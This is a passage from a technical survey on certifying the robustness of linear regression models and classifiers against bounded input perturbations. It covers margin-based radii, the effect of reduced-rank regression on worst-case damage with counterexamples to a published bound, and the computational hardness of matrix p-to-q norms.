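With r = 2, the row aggregate equals √(‖W‖F² + m), where m is the number of outputs. This rises with the squared Frobenius norm when the weights are small, as a ridge penalty does, and with the unsquared norm when they are large. Both relaxations take little compute to evaluate because they need only sums over the entries of W. Nietert and Kuhn instead penalise the spectral norm directly, which requires a full singular value decomposition at every step of their faster algorithm.

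Chen and Paschalidis tested their relaxations on synthetic data with five correlated inputs, three outputs, and true coefficients drawn from a normal distribution. They generated ten datasets, each with 100 training points and 60 test points, and put outliers only in the test data. The outliers had extra noise in the outputs in one experiment and in the inputs in another. They compared their approach with methods including least squares, ridge, reduced-rank regression (which caps the rank of the coefficient matrix) and principal components regression. They report that their approach reduced predictive error by 7% to 37%. The column version had the smallest error, and its advantage grew with the share of outliers.

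The column version is the looser of the two bounds at r = 2, the value used in this experiment, so the tighter worst-case bound did not give better predictions. The outliers were also random, so the experiment did not measure worst-case error within a budget.

The measure of error is a more serious problem. Chen and Paschalidis weight each model's squared test errors by the inverse covariance of its training errors. A model that fits its training data badly has a large covariance, which scales its test errors down. Without outliers, a model that always predicts zero has the same expected score as one with the true coefficients, about 2.7 for a dataset of this size. Outliers of a given size also raise a poorly fitting model's score less. The measure therefore favours heavily penalised models, and the reported gain may overstate the reduction in actual error.

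In their monograph *Distributionally Robust Learning*, Chen and Paschalidis put the outliers in the training outputs and tested on clean data, using the same measure and 20 datasets. The gains were 1% to 5% with 20% outliers and 3% to 7% with 30%. With 20% outliers, the row aggregate scored 2.55 and least squares 2.66, with standard deviations across datasets of 0.26 and 0.44.

The monograph also tests whether the choice of r matters. With normally distributed true coefficients, the row aggregate scored 3.11 for r = 2 and 3.26 for r = 1. When every input had the same total absolute weight, which should favour r = 1, it scored 3.05 for r = 2 and 3.04 for r = 1.

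### When the highest output decides

Many classifiers compute one score for each class and choose the class with the highest score. The scores may then move a long way without changing the decision, as long as they keep their order. Let k be the chosen class and j a rival, and let Mⱼ be the margin, the amount by which score k exceeds score j. A perturbation changes this margin by (wₖ − wⱼ)·δ, so the rival cannot overtake k if

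ε‖wₖ − wⱼ‖∗ < Mⱼ.

The certified radius is the smallest value of Mⱼ/‖wₖ − wⱼ‖∗ over all rivals.

Steunou and colleagues prove that this condition is sufficient for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets in two theorems about linear classifiers with several classes. Their classifier first projects the input onto a smaller set of features, so the row for each class is the product of that class's weights and the projection matrix. The radius is also exact, because some perturbation attains the dual-norm bound. At a budget equal to the radius, the worst perturbation for the closest rival produces a tie, and any larger budget allows that rival to score highest.

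The class with the second-highest score may not be the closest rival in this sense. If the running example is a classifier that chooses the second class with a margin of 1 over the first, the difference between their rows is (2, −1, −1, −1), with ℓ2 norm √7 ≈ 2.646, so the ℓ2 radius is 0.378. A third class with weights (−3, 0, 0, 0) and a constant that puts it 1.5 below the chosen class has the lowest score of the three. But its row differs from the chosen row by (6, 0, 0, 0), so it can overtake the chosen class at a smaller radius, 1.5/6 = 0.25.

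### The cost of a certificate for the whole vector

A common alternative uses only the sensitivity of the whole score vector. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove that a classifier keeps its decision under every ℓ2 perturbation smaller than

margin / (√2 × L),

where the margin is the one over the runner-up and L is an upper bound on the classifier's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch a change in its input. For a linear model this constant is the spectral norm. The √2 appears because the gap between two entries of a list changes by at most √2 times the ℓ2 size of the change in the list.

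Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, state the result for any ℓp budget, with L measured from ℓp to ℓp and 2^(1/q) in place of √2, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For the two-class example with a margin of 1, the two methods give these radii:

| Budget | Norm of the row difference | Exact radius | Radius from the whole-vector bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| ℓ2 | 2.646 | 0.378 | 0.219 |
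| ℓ∞ | 5 | 0.2 | 0.125 |

The whole-vector certificate is smaller because it includes changes that move both scores in the same direction. The worst direction for the spectral norm raises the two scores in the ratio 0.42 to 0.91, and only part of that movement changes the gap between them.

The whole-vector radius can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the exact radius. Adding the same list of weights to every row changes every score by the same amount, so the decisions and the differences between rows stay the same. If we add (10, 0, 0, 0) to both rows of the running example, the exact ℓ2 radius stays at 0.378, but the spectral norm rises from 3.226 to 17.07 and the whole-vector radius drops from 0.219 to 0.041.

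For the same reason, subtracting the average row from every row before computing the spectral norm can tighten the ℓ2 bound. This never increases the spectral norm, and with two classes it makes the bound exact. In the running example, the centred rows are (−1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (1, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5), and their spectral norm is 1.871, which gives a bound of √2 × 1.871 = 2.646. The model with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) needs no centring, because the gap between its outputs is already one of its most sensitive combinations of outputs.

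With three or more classes, the centred bound may still be loose, because one spectral norm has to cover every pair of classes. Tsuzuku and colleagues also prove a version for networks that uses the difference between two rows of the last layer, and use that version in their experiments.

The radius of a decision does not depend on the scale of the scores, unlike a bound on the prediction change. Multiplying W and b by ten multiplies both the margin and the norm of the row difference by ten, so the radius stays the same. Shrinking W and b by the same factor therefore lowers every bound on the change in scores but makes no decision more robust.

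### Training with row differences

Tsuzuku and colleagues also build the certificate into training. For a desired radius c, they add √2 × c × L to every score except that of the correct class before they compute the loss, so training pushes the correct class to outscore the others by at least this margin. For a linear classifier with correct class k, a sharper version adds c‖wₖ − wⱼ‖∗ to the score of each other class j.

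If the loss depends only on the strongest rival, the sharper version gives the exact worst-case loss. The usual log-loss is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. Each class's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, so this loss depends on all the scores. The handicap gives only an upper bound on it, and the row aggregate is loose for the same reason: one perturbation usually can't raise every rival's score relative to the correct class's as much as possible at once.

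*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) trains networks to increase the radius itself. It divides the score gap to each rival class by the Lipschitz constant of that gap and takes the smallest ratio, which for a linear classifier is the exact radius. Because the minimum is not differentiable everywhere, training uses a smooth lower bound that takes all the scores into account.

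*Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021) scales each row of a network's last layer to ℓ2 length 1 and leaves its direction free. Earlier methods also required the rows to be perpendicular, so changing one row meant adjusting all the others, which is awkward with many classes. The difference between two perpendicular rows of length 1 always has ℓ2 length √2, while for rows at an angle θ the length is 2 sin(θ/2), which ranges from 0 to 2. *LipShiFT* (2025) uses the same normalised layer in a vision transformer.

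Normalising the rows can change the model's decisions, so it has to be part of training. In the running example, it divides the first score by 2 and the second by 3. The rows are 60 degrees apart, so their difference has length 1 after normalising. However, an input with original scores of 5 and 6 would then score 2.5 and 2, and switch from the second class to the first.

Chen and Paschalidis also apply their robust approach to classification with the log-loss. They penalize label changes so heavily that the attacker can only move inputs. For an input of class k, the gradient of the log-loss is a weighted average of the differences wⱼ − wₖ, so its dual norm is at most the largest dual norm among those differences. An attacker can raise the loss at a rate arbitrarily close to this bound by moving a small share of inputs far enough. The exact penalty is therefore ε times the largest dual norm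 of wⱼ − wₖ, where k is any class that occurs in the training data and j is any other class.

Their own penalty is much larger. With ℓ2 distances, it is √K times the Frobenius norm of W plus the sum of the row norms, where K is the number of classes. For the running example, this is 10.10, while the exact value is 2.65. Part of the excess comes from the factor √K, which they get by bounding each class probability by 1. This factor is unnecessary because the probabilities add up to 1, so the probability vector has ℓ2 norm at most 1. Tuning ε can compensate for a constant factor, but their penalty also depends on weights that all rows share, which affect neither the log-loss nor any decision.

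To measure robustness, Chen and Paschalidis computed the smallest ℓ1 change that alters the label of any test point. For a linear classifier, this is the margin divided by the largest absolute entry of the row difference, minimised over rival classes and test points. They report that their methods improved this value by 100% over the other methods, from 0.01 to 0.02, while accuracy stayed at about 65%. Because these values are rounded to two decimal places, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 5. The standard deviations across the ten runs were 0.03 and 0.01 for their two methods, at least as large as the difference. Each run's value also depends only on the test point closest to a decision boundary, so it could double without any change in the radius of a typical input.

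## How rank affects a certificate

None of the exact bounds so far contains the rank of W, and rank alone cannot bound the worst case because it ignores the scale of the weights. But statisticians often cap the rank when they fit several outputs together, which raises the question of how the cap affects robustness. In *Does Knowing More Make You Easier to Trick?*, Choi (2025) proposed to relate rank and row norms to the spectral norm. Choi also hypothesized that regressors that tie their outputs together predict better but are easier to attack.

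### Rank and the Frobenius norm

The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared singular values. A matrix of rank r has r nonzero singular values, none larger than σ1, so

σ1 ≤ ‖W‖F ≤ √r · σ1.

A user who knows only the Frobenius norm and the rank can therefore bound the spectral norm from both sides. In the running example, the bounds are 3.606/√2 = 2.550 and 3.606, and the true value is 3.226.

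Rank is a crude basis for this conversion because it counts a tiny singular value the same as a large one. Changing one weight of a rank-one model by a millionth can raise its rank to two while barely affecting the worst case. *Optimal Selection of Reduced Rank Estimators of High-Dimensional Matrices* (Bunea, She and Wegkamp, 2011) gives the example of a rank-100 matrix with three large singular values and 97 near zero.

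The stable rank takes the sizes into account:

stable rank = ‖W‖F² / σ1².

The stable rank lies between 1 and the rank, as *Lecture notes* (2020) show with the inequality above. *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) adds that it changes continuously with the matrix, which makes it better suited to numerical work than the rank. In the running example, the stable rank is 13/10.405 = 1.25. Its square root, 1.118, is the factor by which the Frobenius certificate exceeds the spectral one.

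The stable rank doesn't measure robustness either. Scaling all the weights leaves it unchanged, but changing the units can alter it. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) points out that multiplying by an invertible matrix can change the stable rank drastically, although it never changes the rank. Converting sensor one from metres to centimetres is such a multiplication, and it lowers the stable rank of the running example from 1.25 to 1.0003.

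The same paper notes that part of a matrix can have a higher stable rank than the whole. For example, diag(10, 1, 1) has a stable rank of 1.02. If a defender verifies the first input, only the other two columns matter, and their stable rank is 2. The spectral norm falls from 10 to 1, so the model becomes ten times safer even though its stable rank nearly doubles.

### Directions with no effect, and random perturbations

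A model with d inputs and rank r ignores d − r perpendicular input directions. The running example ignores two, and a model with 10,000 inputs and 10 outputs ignores at least 9,990. In *Reduced rank regression for neural communication*, Wu and Pillow (2025) study models that predict activity in one brain region from activity in another, and they call the ignored directions the private dimensions of the input region.

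An attacker can simply avoid the private dimensions, so they don't reduce the worst case. They do reduce the effect of a perturbation that points in a random direction. Let δ have length ε and a direction drawn uniformly from the sphere. By symmetry, its entries are uncorrelated and each has mean square ε²/d. Output i changes by wᵢ·δ, which has mean square ε²‖wᵢ‖₂²/d. Adding these over the outputs gives

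mean of ‖Wδ‖₂² = ε²‖W‖F² / d.

(Wu and Pillow use the version for inputs with any covariance Σ, the trace of WΣWᵀ, to measure how much variance one brain region passes to another.)

The worst-case squared change in the outputs is ε²σ1². The ratio of the average squared change to this worst case is the stable rank divided by d, which is at most r/d, so rank limits the average effect relative to the worst one. For the running example with ε = 0.1, a random perturbation changes the outputs by a root mean square of 0.180, compared with a worst case of 0.323. With 10,000 inputs and the same stable rank, the root mean square would be only 1.1% of the worst case.

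A penalty on the Frobenius norm directly reduces the average effect of a perturbation, but it reduces the worst effect only indirectly. Roth and colleagues likewise did not expect such a penalty to protect a network against ℓ2 attacks as well as their spectral norm penalty would.

### Cutting the running example to rank one

The simplest way to lower the rank of a fitted model is to truncate its singular value decomposition, which means keeping the r largest singular values and setting the others to zero. The result is the closest matrix of rank r to W in the Frobenius norm. For the running example and r = 1, it is

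```
W₁ =   1.33   0.18   0.18   0.18
       2.84   0.38   0.38   0.38
```

The largest singular value is still 3.226, so the worst-case ℓ2 change under an ℓ2 budget is unchanged. The second singular value has dropped from 1.611 to zero, which lowers the root mean square effect of a random perturbation from 0.180 to 0.161. Nietert and Kuhn's spectral penalty instead lowers the largest singular values first.

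The individual outputs change more. This table gives the dual norm of each row before and after the cut.

| Budget | First output (sum) | Second output (sensor one) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 → 1.33 | 3 → 2.84 |
| ℓ2 | 2 → 1.37 | 3 → 2.92 |
| ℓ∞ | 4 → 1.87 | 3 → 4.00 |

Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the rank cut raises the worst change in the second output from 0.3 to 0.4. The cut projects each row onto the direction v1, which can never increase the row's ℓ2 norm. But it also spreads a row's weight from one sensor to all four, and that can increase the row's ℓ1 norm, which determines the worst change under an ℓ∞ budget.

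For the whole output vector, the cut lowers most of the nine induced norms, but the 2→2 norm stays at 3.226 and the 1→1 norm rises from 4 to 4.18. The ∞→∞ norm falls only from 4 to 3.997, and only because the first output was the more sensitive one before the cut. If the weights in the first row were 0.7 instead of 1, the cut would raise the ∞→∞ norm from 3 to 3.51.

These numbers conflict with an early argument for low rank. *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) observes that a perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of ε can have ℓ2 length √d·ε, and infers that reducing the effective dimension "seems to be favorable to adversarial robustness". For a linear model of rank one, only the part of δ along v1 matters, and the largest ℓ2 change in the output is εσ1‖v1‖₁. The factor ‖v1‖₁ ranges from 1, when v1 involves a single feature, to √d, when v1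 weighs all features equally, so an ℓ∞ attack can still put its full ℓ2 length of √d·ε along the one remaining direction.

Evidence from neural networks also suggests that rank is a poor guide to robustness. Park, Schotthöfer and Schnake, in *Exploring Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Low-rank Constrained Neural Networks*, report that low-rank training often makes networks less robust, while influencing the singular values during training makes them more robust. Schotthöfer et al. (2025), in *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness Under Adversarial Attacks*, add a penalty that controls the condition number (the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest) of each layer's low-rank core. Their networks reached more than 94% compression and matched or exceeded uncompressed networks' accuracy under attack.

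### How reduced-rank regression chooses its weights

Reduced-rank regression applies the cap during fitting, by minimising the squared training error over all weight matrices of rank at most r. Bunea and colleagues trace the method to work by Anderson in 1951 and the name to Izenman in 1975. Ordinary least squares fits each output separately, ignoring any connection between them. A rank cap makes all the outputs depend on the same few combinations of the inputs, which leaves fewer parameters to estimate. With 50 inputs and 20 outputs, an unrestricted W has 1,000 free parameters, while a W of rank two has 2 × (50 + 20 − 2) = 136.

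It is tempting to assume that the solution is the truncated least-squares matrix. Wu and Pillow raise this guess in their tutorial in order to warn that it is wrong. The standard solution truncates the fitted values. Let X be the n × d matrix of training inputs, Y the matrix of targets, and W the least-squares weights, so that the fitted values are Ŷ = XWᵀ. Then:

1. Find the r perpendicular output directions in which the fitted values have the largest mean square. These are the top r eigenvectors of WXᵀXWᵀ.
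2. Let P be the m × m matrix that projects outputs onto those directions.
3. The solution is Wr = PW.

Mukherjee and Zhu (2011), in *Reduced Rank Ridge Regression and Its Kernel Extensions*, give a short proof. For any candidate weights A, Pythagoras's theorem splits the training error into two parts:

‖Y − XAᵀ‖F² = ‖Y − Ŷ‖F² + ‖Ŷ − XAᵀ‖F².

The first part does not depend on A. In the second, XAᵀ has rank at most r, so it can be no closer to Ŷ than the truncated singular value decomposition of Ŷ is. That truncation is ŶP = X(PW)ᵀ, so the weights PW achieve the minimum.

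Rudkiewicz and Verbockhaven (2026), in *On Reduced Rank Regression*, prove that two other published formulas give the same solution. One of them truncates WS^(1/2), where S = XᵀX/n is the matrix of average products of the inputs, and multiplies the result by S^(−1/2). The method therefore keeps a direction if it has large weights and the training inputs vary a lot along it. *The optimal low-rank solution for multivariate linear regression* also rewrites the loss as a distance from WS^(1/2). If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal mean squares, S is a multiple of the identity, and the method gives the same answer as truncating W.

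The formulas agree in exact arithmetic but not always on a computer. Rudkiewicz and Verbockhaven ran all three formulas in single precision on a graphics processor, with linearly dependent inputs. In some tests, two of them had training errors 100 to 1,000 times as large as the third. A certificate should therefore use the weights that the program returned rather than the ones predicted by theory.

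### Four bounds on the effect of a rank cap

Choi and Alfeld (2025), in *Theoretical Bounds on the Adversarial Robustness of Reduced-Rank Regression*, compare the worst-case damage to a model before and after the cap. With an ellipsoidal budget set by G and output weights V, the damage per unit of budget is the spectral norm of VWG⁻¹. The training loss uses the same V. Their measure is the ratio

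h = ‖VWG⁻¹‖ / ‖VWrG⁻¹‖.

If h is 2, the cap halves the damage. If h is 1/2, the cap doubles it. Their four theorems cover increasingly general choices of V and G, with κ now denoting the condition number:

| Output weights V | Budget matrix G | Bounds on h |
|---|---|---|
| identity | identity | exactly 1 |
| diagonal | identity | from s/‖V‖ to ‖V‖/s, where s is the r-th smallest singular value of V |
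| any invertible matrix | identity | from 1/κ(V) to κ(V) |
| any invertible matrix | any invertible matrix | from 1/(κ(V)κ(G)) to κ(V)κ(G) |

For example, if errors in the second of two outputs count double and r = 1, then h lies between 1/2 and 2 by the second theorem. Choi and Alfeld conclude that with plain squared error and a Euclidean budget, a user can choose the rank based on accuracy alone. They warn that a rank cap can change robustness dramatically in more general settings.

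All four proofs use the equality ‖W‖ = ‖Wr‖. Choi and Alfeld derive it from the premise that reduced-rank regression truncates the least-squares matrix, and they support this premise by citing a theorem in Reinsel and Velu's textbook. But the procedure that Bunea and colleagues take from Reinsel and Velu finds its directions from the fitted values, as in the steps above. The premise is therefore true when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal mean squares, but it can fail otherwise.

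### A counterexample with two samples

Take two training samples. The first has input (1, 0) and target (5, 0), and the second has input (0, 10) and target (0, 10). Then XᵀX = diag(1, 100), and least squares fits both samples exactly with W = diag(5, 1).

The squared fitted values sum to 25 in the first output and 100 in the second. Reduced-rank regression with r = 1 therefore keeps the second output and returns diag(0, 1), with a training error of 25. Truncating W would keep the larger weight and return diag(5, 0), with a training error of 100.

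| Model | Weights | Training error | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | diag(5, 1) | 0 | 5 |
| Reduced-rank regression | diag(0, 1) | 25 | 1 |
| Truncated least squares | diag(5, 0) | 100 | 5 |

The cap lowers the spectral norm from 5 to 1, so h is 5, while the first theorem's upper bound is 1. The example also contradicts the other three upper bounds, which equal 1 when V and G are the identity, as those theorems allow. No other function of V and G could replace these bounds, because the ratio can be arbitrarily large. If the first target is (k, 0) and the second input and target are both (0, t) with t > k, the ratio is k, and k can be any size.

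Standardising the inputs does not restore the theorem. Suppose two inputs both have mean square 1 and a correlation of 0.95, and the least-squares weights are

```
W =   −1    3
       3   −1
```

This matrix stretches the direction (1, 1) by a factor of 2 and the direction (1, −1) by a factor of 4. The inputs usually rise and fall together, so their mean square is 1.95 along the first direction and 0.05 along the second. The fitted values have mean squares of 4 × 1.95 = 7.8 and 16 × 0.05 = 0.8. Capping the rank at one keeps only the first direction, which halves the spectral norm from 4 to 2. Mukherjee and Zhu use inputs with the same correlation to show that reduced-rank regression can estimate a rank of one when the true rank is two, because the data hardly vary in the second direction.

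In both examples, the certificate improves because the model stops responding to something that rarely appears in the data. This can greatly reduce accuracy. At the first of the two training samples, the least-squares model has no residual, so its error under an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 is at most 0.5. The rank-one model predicts (0, 0) there instead of (5, 0). Its bound on the prediction change is five times smaller, but its worst-case error is 5.001, about ten times larger.

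### Why the cap never raises the damage

The standard solution also leads to a lower bound on h that is stronger than any in the last three theorems. Minimising the weighted loss is the same as fitting the weighted targets Vy with the weights VA. Because V is invertible, VA has the same rank as A. The least-squares weights for the new targets are VW, so the standard solution applies directly and gives

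VWr = PVW,

where P now projects onto the leading directions of the weighted fitted values. This agrees with the formula that Wu and Pillow derive for outputs with correlated noise, if VᵀV is the inverse of the noise covariance.

A projection never makes a list longer in the ℓ2 norm. So for every perturbation δ,

‖VWrδ‖₂ = ‖PVWδ‖₂ ≤ ‖VWδ‖₂.

The cap therefore cannot increase the largest weighted change over any set of perturbations, whether a ball, an ellipsoid or a box. In all four of Choi and Alfeld's settings, h is at least 1. Their advice to choose the rank for accuracy alone is safe in each with respect to the prediction change, and their general bounds allow for a loss of robustness that cannot occur.

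How far the damage can fall depends on the training inputs. Suppose S is invertible. Reduced-rank regression truncates the matrix VWS^(1/2), which preserves its largest singular value, so

‖VWrS^(1/2)‖ = ‖VWS^(1/2)‖.

To get from this matrix to the one in the damage formula, write VWG⁻¹ as VWS^(1/2) times the inverse of GS^(1/2). The norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, so

‖VWG⁻¹‖ ≤ ‖VWS^(1/2)‖ × ‖(GS^(1/2))⁻¹‖.

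In the same way, VWrS^(1/2) is VWrG⁻¹ times GS^(1/2), so

‖VWrS^(1/2)‖ ≤ ‖VWrG⁻¹‖ × ‖GS^(1/2)‖.

Combining these with the equality gives

1 ≤ h ≤ κ(GS^(1/2)).

The output weights V do not appear in this bound. With a Euclidean budget, the upper limit on h is 10 for the two-sample data, where h is 5, and 6.2 for the correlated inputs, where h is 2. The upper limit can't be improved in general, because in the two-sample construction the limit is t, and h is just below t when k is just below t.

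The bound also shows that the cap has no effect when GᵀG is proportional to S⁻¹, since then κ(GS^(1/2)) = 1 and h is exactly 1. This choice of G gives a Mahalanobis budget based on the training inputs. For the two-sample data, the budget lets the second input change ten times as much as the first, so the output that an attacker can move furthest is the second, which the cap preserves.

When the inputs are linearly dependent, least squares has many solutions, and the argument applies only to the one with the smallest weights, which the standard formulas return. Another solver could add weights along a direction in which the training inputs never vary. This need not change the fit or the rank, but it can make the damage arbitrarily large.

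The second concerns ridge penalties. Mukherjee and Zhu show that with a penalty of fixed strength λ, the solution under the cap is a projection of the ordinary ridge solution, so the cap again cannot raise the damage. But if the user tunes λ separately for each model, the capped model may get a weaker penalty and larger weights. The tuning can also change the preferred rank. Wu and Pillow predicted the activity of 37 neurons in one visual area of a primate's brain from that of 111 neurons in another. Without a ridge penalty, accuracy on held-out data peaked at a rank of three or four, but with one, it improved up to a rank of seven. A higher chosen rank may therefore come with a stronger penalty on the weights.

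### Outputs that matter more at test time than in training

The guarantee requires the same V in the training loss and in the damage. If a user trains with equal weights and then cares mostly about one output, the cap can make matters worse.

Suppose two uncorrelated inputs have mean squares of 1 and 100, and the least-squares weights are (5, 1) for the first output and (0, 1) for the second. Reduced-rank regression with equal output weights and r = 1 returns these rows:

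```
W₁ =   2.81   1.06
       2.48   0.93
```

The second output originally did not depend on the first input. It must now be a fixed multiple of the first output, so it depends on the first input nearly half as strongly as the first output used to. Its ℓ2 row norm rises from 1 to 2.65, although the spectral norm of the whole model falls from 5.10 to 4.01.

If errors in the second output count ten times as much as errors in the first, the damage under a Euclidean budget depends on whether the training loss used those weights:

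| Model | Worst weighted change per unit of budget |
|---|---|
| Least squares | 10.07 |
| Rank one, trained with equal weights | 26.7 |
| Rank one, trained with the weights 1 and 10 | 10.06 |

This only partly supports the hypothesis in Choi's proposal. Tying outputs together through a rank cap cannot make the whole output vector easier to move, if the user measures movement the same way the training loss measures error, but it can make a single output easier to move, because that output may become sensitive to input changes that affect the others.

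Choi and Alfeld also present their bounds as theoretical support for experiments in which reduced-rank models were less robust than full-rank ones. They attribute those results to outliers in the data, and the remedy they cite changes the training procedure. Outliers in training data can change which directions the method keeps and how large the fitted weights are. The comparison between W and Wr assumes the same training data for both models, so it doesn't cover failures caused by such outliers.

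## Which of these norms can be computed

A certificate needs the value of a norm, or at least an upper bound on it, and some norms are far harder to compute than others. Guth, Maldague and Urschel (2023), in *Estimating the matrix p → q norm*, list only three cases that a computer can solve efficiently for every matrix: the 1→q norm (the largest column), the p→∞ norm (the largest row) and the 2→2 norm (the largest singular value). Together they cover six of the nine usual pairs:

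| Budget | Change in ℓ1 | Change in ℓ2 | Change in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | largest column, in ℓ1 | largest column, in ℓ2 | largest absolute entry |
| ℓ2 | NP-hard | largest singular value | largest row, in ℓ2 |
| ℓ∞ | NP-hard | NP-hard | largest row, in ℓ1 |

If a norm is NP-hard to compute, an algorithm that computes it in time polynomial in the size of the matrix would prove P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

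### The ∞→2 norm as a search over signs

Some corner of the ℓ∞ cube is always a worst case, so the ∞→2 norm is the largest ‖Ws‖₂ over all vectors s whose d entries are each +1 or −1. Reversing every sign in s leaves ‖Ws‖₂ the same, so there are 2^(d−1) sign patterns to check, or eight for four sensors.

Physicists face almost the same search when they use the ∞→1 norm to test whether correlations between distant measurements could have a classical explanation. *Classical bounds on correlation-type Bell expressions and linear prepare-and-measure witnesses* (Márton, Bene and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that orders the sign patterns so that each differs from the last in one sign, so it only has to update a running total. It computed the norm of a 42 × 42 matrix in three minutes on one graphics card. Each further sign doubles the time, so a thousand cards could handle only about ten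 more signs in the same time. On one card, 50 signs would take 13 hours, 60 would take a year and a half, and 70 would take 1,500 years.

The ∞→1 and 2→1 norms are easier to compute when the model has few outputs. The ∞→1 norm is the same for W and its transpose, so the smaller of m and d determines the number of sign patterns to check. Computing the 2→1 norm requires checking only the 2^(m−1) patterns of output signs, which is 512 for ten outputs, regardless of the number of features.

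For the ∞→2 norm, the perturbation that most changes a combination of outputs with weights a has the signs of Wᵀa. As the weights vary, a sign flips only when a becomes perpendicular to a column of W. With two outputs and d features, turning a through a half-circle causes at most d flips, so at most d sign patterns can be the worst. For a matrix of rank r, the number of candidates grows roughly as d^(r−1). Low rank therefore limits the work of finding the worst case, though it doesn't bound its size. With 10,000 features, a rank of two leaves at most 10,000 candidates, whereas a rank of ten can leave about 3 × 10³⁰.

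*Exact classical bounds of bipartite correlation Bell inequalities using improved branch-and-bound* (Márton, Diviánszky and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that fixes the signs one at a time and drops a partial pattern once no completion of it can beat the best pattern found so far. In the paper's example with four signs, the best value so far is 24. One choice of three signs gives a partial total of 12, and the fourth row can add at most 8, so neither completion can exceed 20 and the search skips both. The program found exact ∞→1 norms for matrices up to 130 × 130. The time still grows exponentially in the worst case, and how much the search can skip depends on the matrix.

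### What the hardness theorems rule out

Hendrickx and Olshevsky (2009), in *Matrix p-norms are NP-hard to approximate if p ≠ 1, 2, ∞*, give a simple picture of the difficulty. Suppose some pairs of sensors are linked, and the model outputs the difference between the two readings for each link. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 1 raises some readings by 1 and lowers the others by 1. An output changes by 2 if its two readings moved in opposite directions and stays the same otherwise. The ∞→q norm is therefore 2c^(1/q), where c is the largest number of links that can run between the two groups when the sensors are divided in two. Finding c is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard. For three sensors with all three pairs linked, c is 2 and the ∞→2 norm is √8 ≈ 2.83.

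Hendrickx and Olshevsky credit Rohn with the proof that the ∞→1 norm is NP-hard. Steinberg extended the result in a thesis to every p→q norm with q < p, which covers all three hard entries in the table. Hendrickx and Olshevsky add two results about approximation, both assuming P ≠ NP:

- For any finite rational p other than 1 and 2, no algorithm computes the p→p norm to relative error η in time polynomial in the size of the matrix and 1/η.
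- For any rational q ≥ 1, no polynomial-time algorithm computes the ∞→q norm to within a certain fixed relative error. For q = 2, their proof puts this error at about 0.75%.

Later work raised the relative error within which approximation is known to be NP-hard from 0.75% to about 25%. *Tight Hardness of the Non-commutative Grothendieck Problem* (Briët, Regev and Saket, 2014) proves that approximating the 2→1 norm within any factor below √(π/2) ≈ 1.253 is NP-hard. Transposing the matrix gives the same result for the ∞→2 norm. *Inapproximability of Matrix p → q Norms* (Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) extends this to p→q norms for all p ≥ 2 ≥ q. The threshold is 1/(γp∗γq), where γr is the r-th root of the average of |g|^r for a standard normal variable g, and p∗ is the dual exponent of p. Since γ1 = √(2/π) and γ2 = 1, the threshold is 1.253 for ∞→2 and π/2 ≈ 1.571 for ∞→1.

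When p ≥ 2 ≥ q, polynomial-time algorithms can approximate the norm within a constant factor. When p ≥ q and both exponents are above 2, or both below, Bhaskara and Vijayaraghavan (2010) prove in *Approximating Matrix p-norms* that approximation within any constant factor is NP-hard, except for the 1→1 and ∞→∞ norms, which have formulas. Under a stronger assumption about NP, they also rule out approximation within a factor of 2^((log n)^(1−c)) for every constant c > 0, where n is the size of the matrix. This factor grows almost as fast as a power of n.

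Less is known when p < q. Bhattiprolu and colleagues prove that the norm is hard to approximate within any constant factor when 1 < p < q < 2 or 2 < p < q < ∞. For 2→q norms with finite q > 2, there is still a wide gap between the approximation factors that algorithms achieve and those that hardness theorems rule out. *Algorithms with Polynomially-Improved Approximation Factors for the 2 → q Norm* (Hopkins and Tiegel, 2026) reduces the factor for the 2→4 norm from d^(1/6) to d^(1/8). With d = 10,000 features, the factor falls from 4.6 to 3.2.

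### Non-negative weights

These theorems concern the hardest matrices, and the norm for a particular model may be easy to compute. The running example has no negative weights, so under an ℓ∞ budget raising every sensor is the worst case for all outputs, and the row aggregate is exact. The same is true of a model with 10,000 features and no negative weights. In the maximum-cut model, by contrast, each row contains a +1 and a −1, so a perturbation that increases the change in one output may cancel the change in another.

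The norm is equally easy to compute for some matrices with negative weights. Objois and Vladu (2025), in *Approximating q → p Norms of Non-Negative Matrices in Nearly-Linear Time*, point out that reversing the signs of whole rows or columns doesn't change the norm, so it is enough if some set of reversals removes every negative entry. No set does this for the model with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), because each reversal changes the sign of two entries and so keeps the number of negative entries odd.

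For finite p ≥ q, non-negative matrices have no general formula, but Bhaskara and Vijayaraghavan prove that a simple iteration finds the norm in polynomial time. Their proof uses an inequality that is useful in its own right. For a non-negative W and any list x of positive numbers with ‖x‖p = 1, compute the ratios

(Wᵀ(Wx)^(q−1))ᵢ / xᵢ^(p−1),

taking powers entry by entry. The largest ratio is at least the q-th power of the p→q norm, and the smallest is at most that power. A single trial list therefore gives a bound on each side.

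When both exponents are 2, the scale of x doesn't matter. In the running example, multiplying x = (37, 5, 5, 5) by W and then by Wᵀ gives (385, 52, 52, 52), so the ratios are 385/37 ≈ 10.4054 and 52/5 = 10.4. The spectral norm lies between their square roots, which puts it between 3.2249 and 3.2258 without an eigenvalue solver.

Objois and Vladu's algorithm is much faster. It starts with a guess V at the norm and repeatedly increases the entries of x whose ratios are large compared with V. It ends by finding either a perturbation whose effect is at least (1 − η)V per unit of budget or a proof that V is too high. Repeating it with different guesses brackets the norm. Its running time is nearly proportional to the number of nonzero weights divided by pη. When p < q, nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm for non-negative matrices in general.

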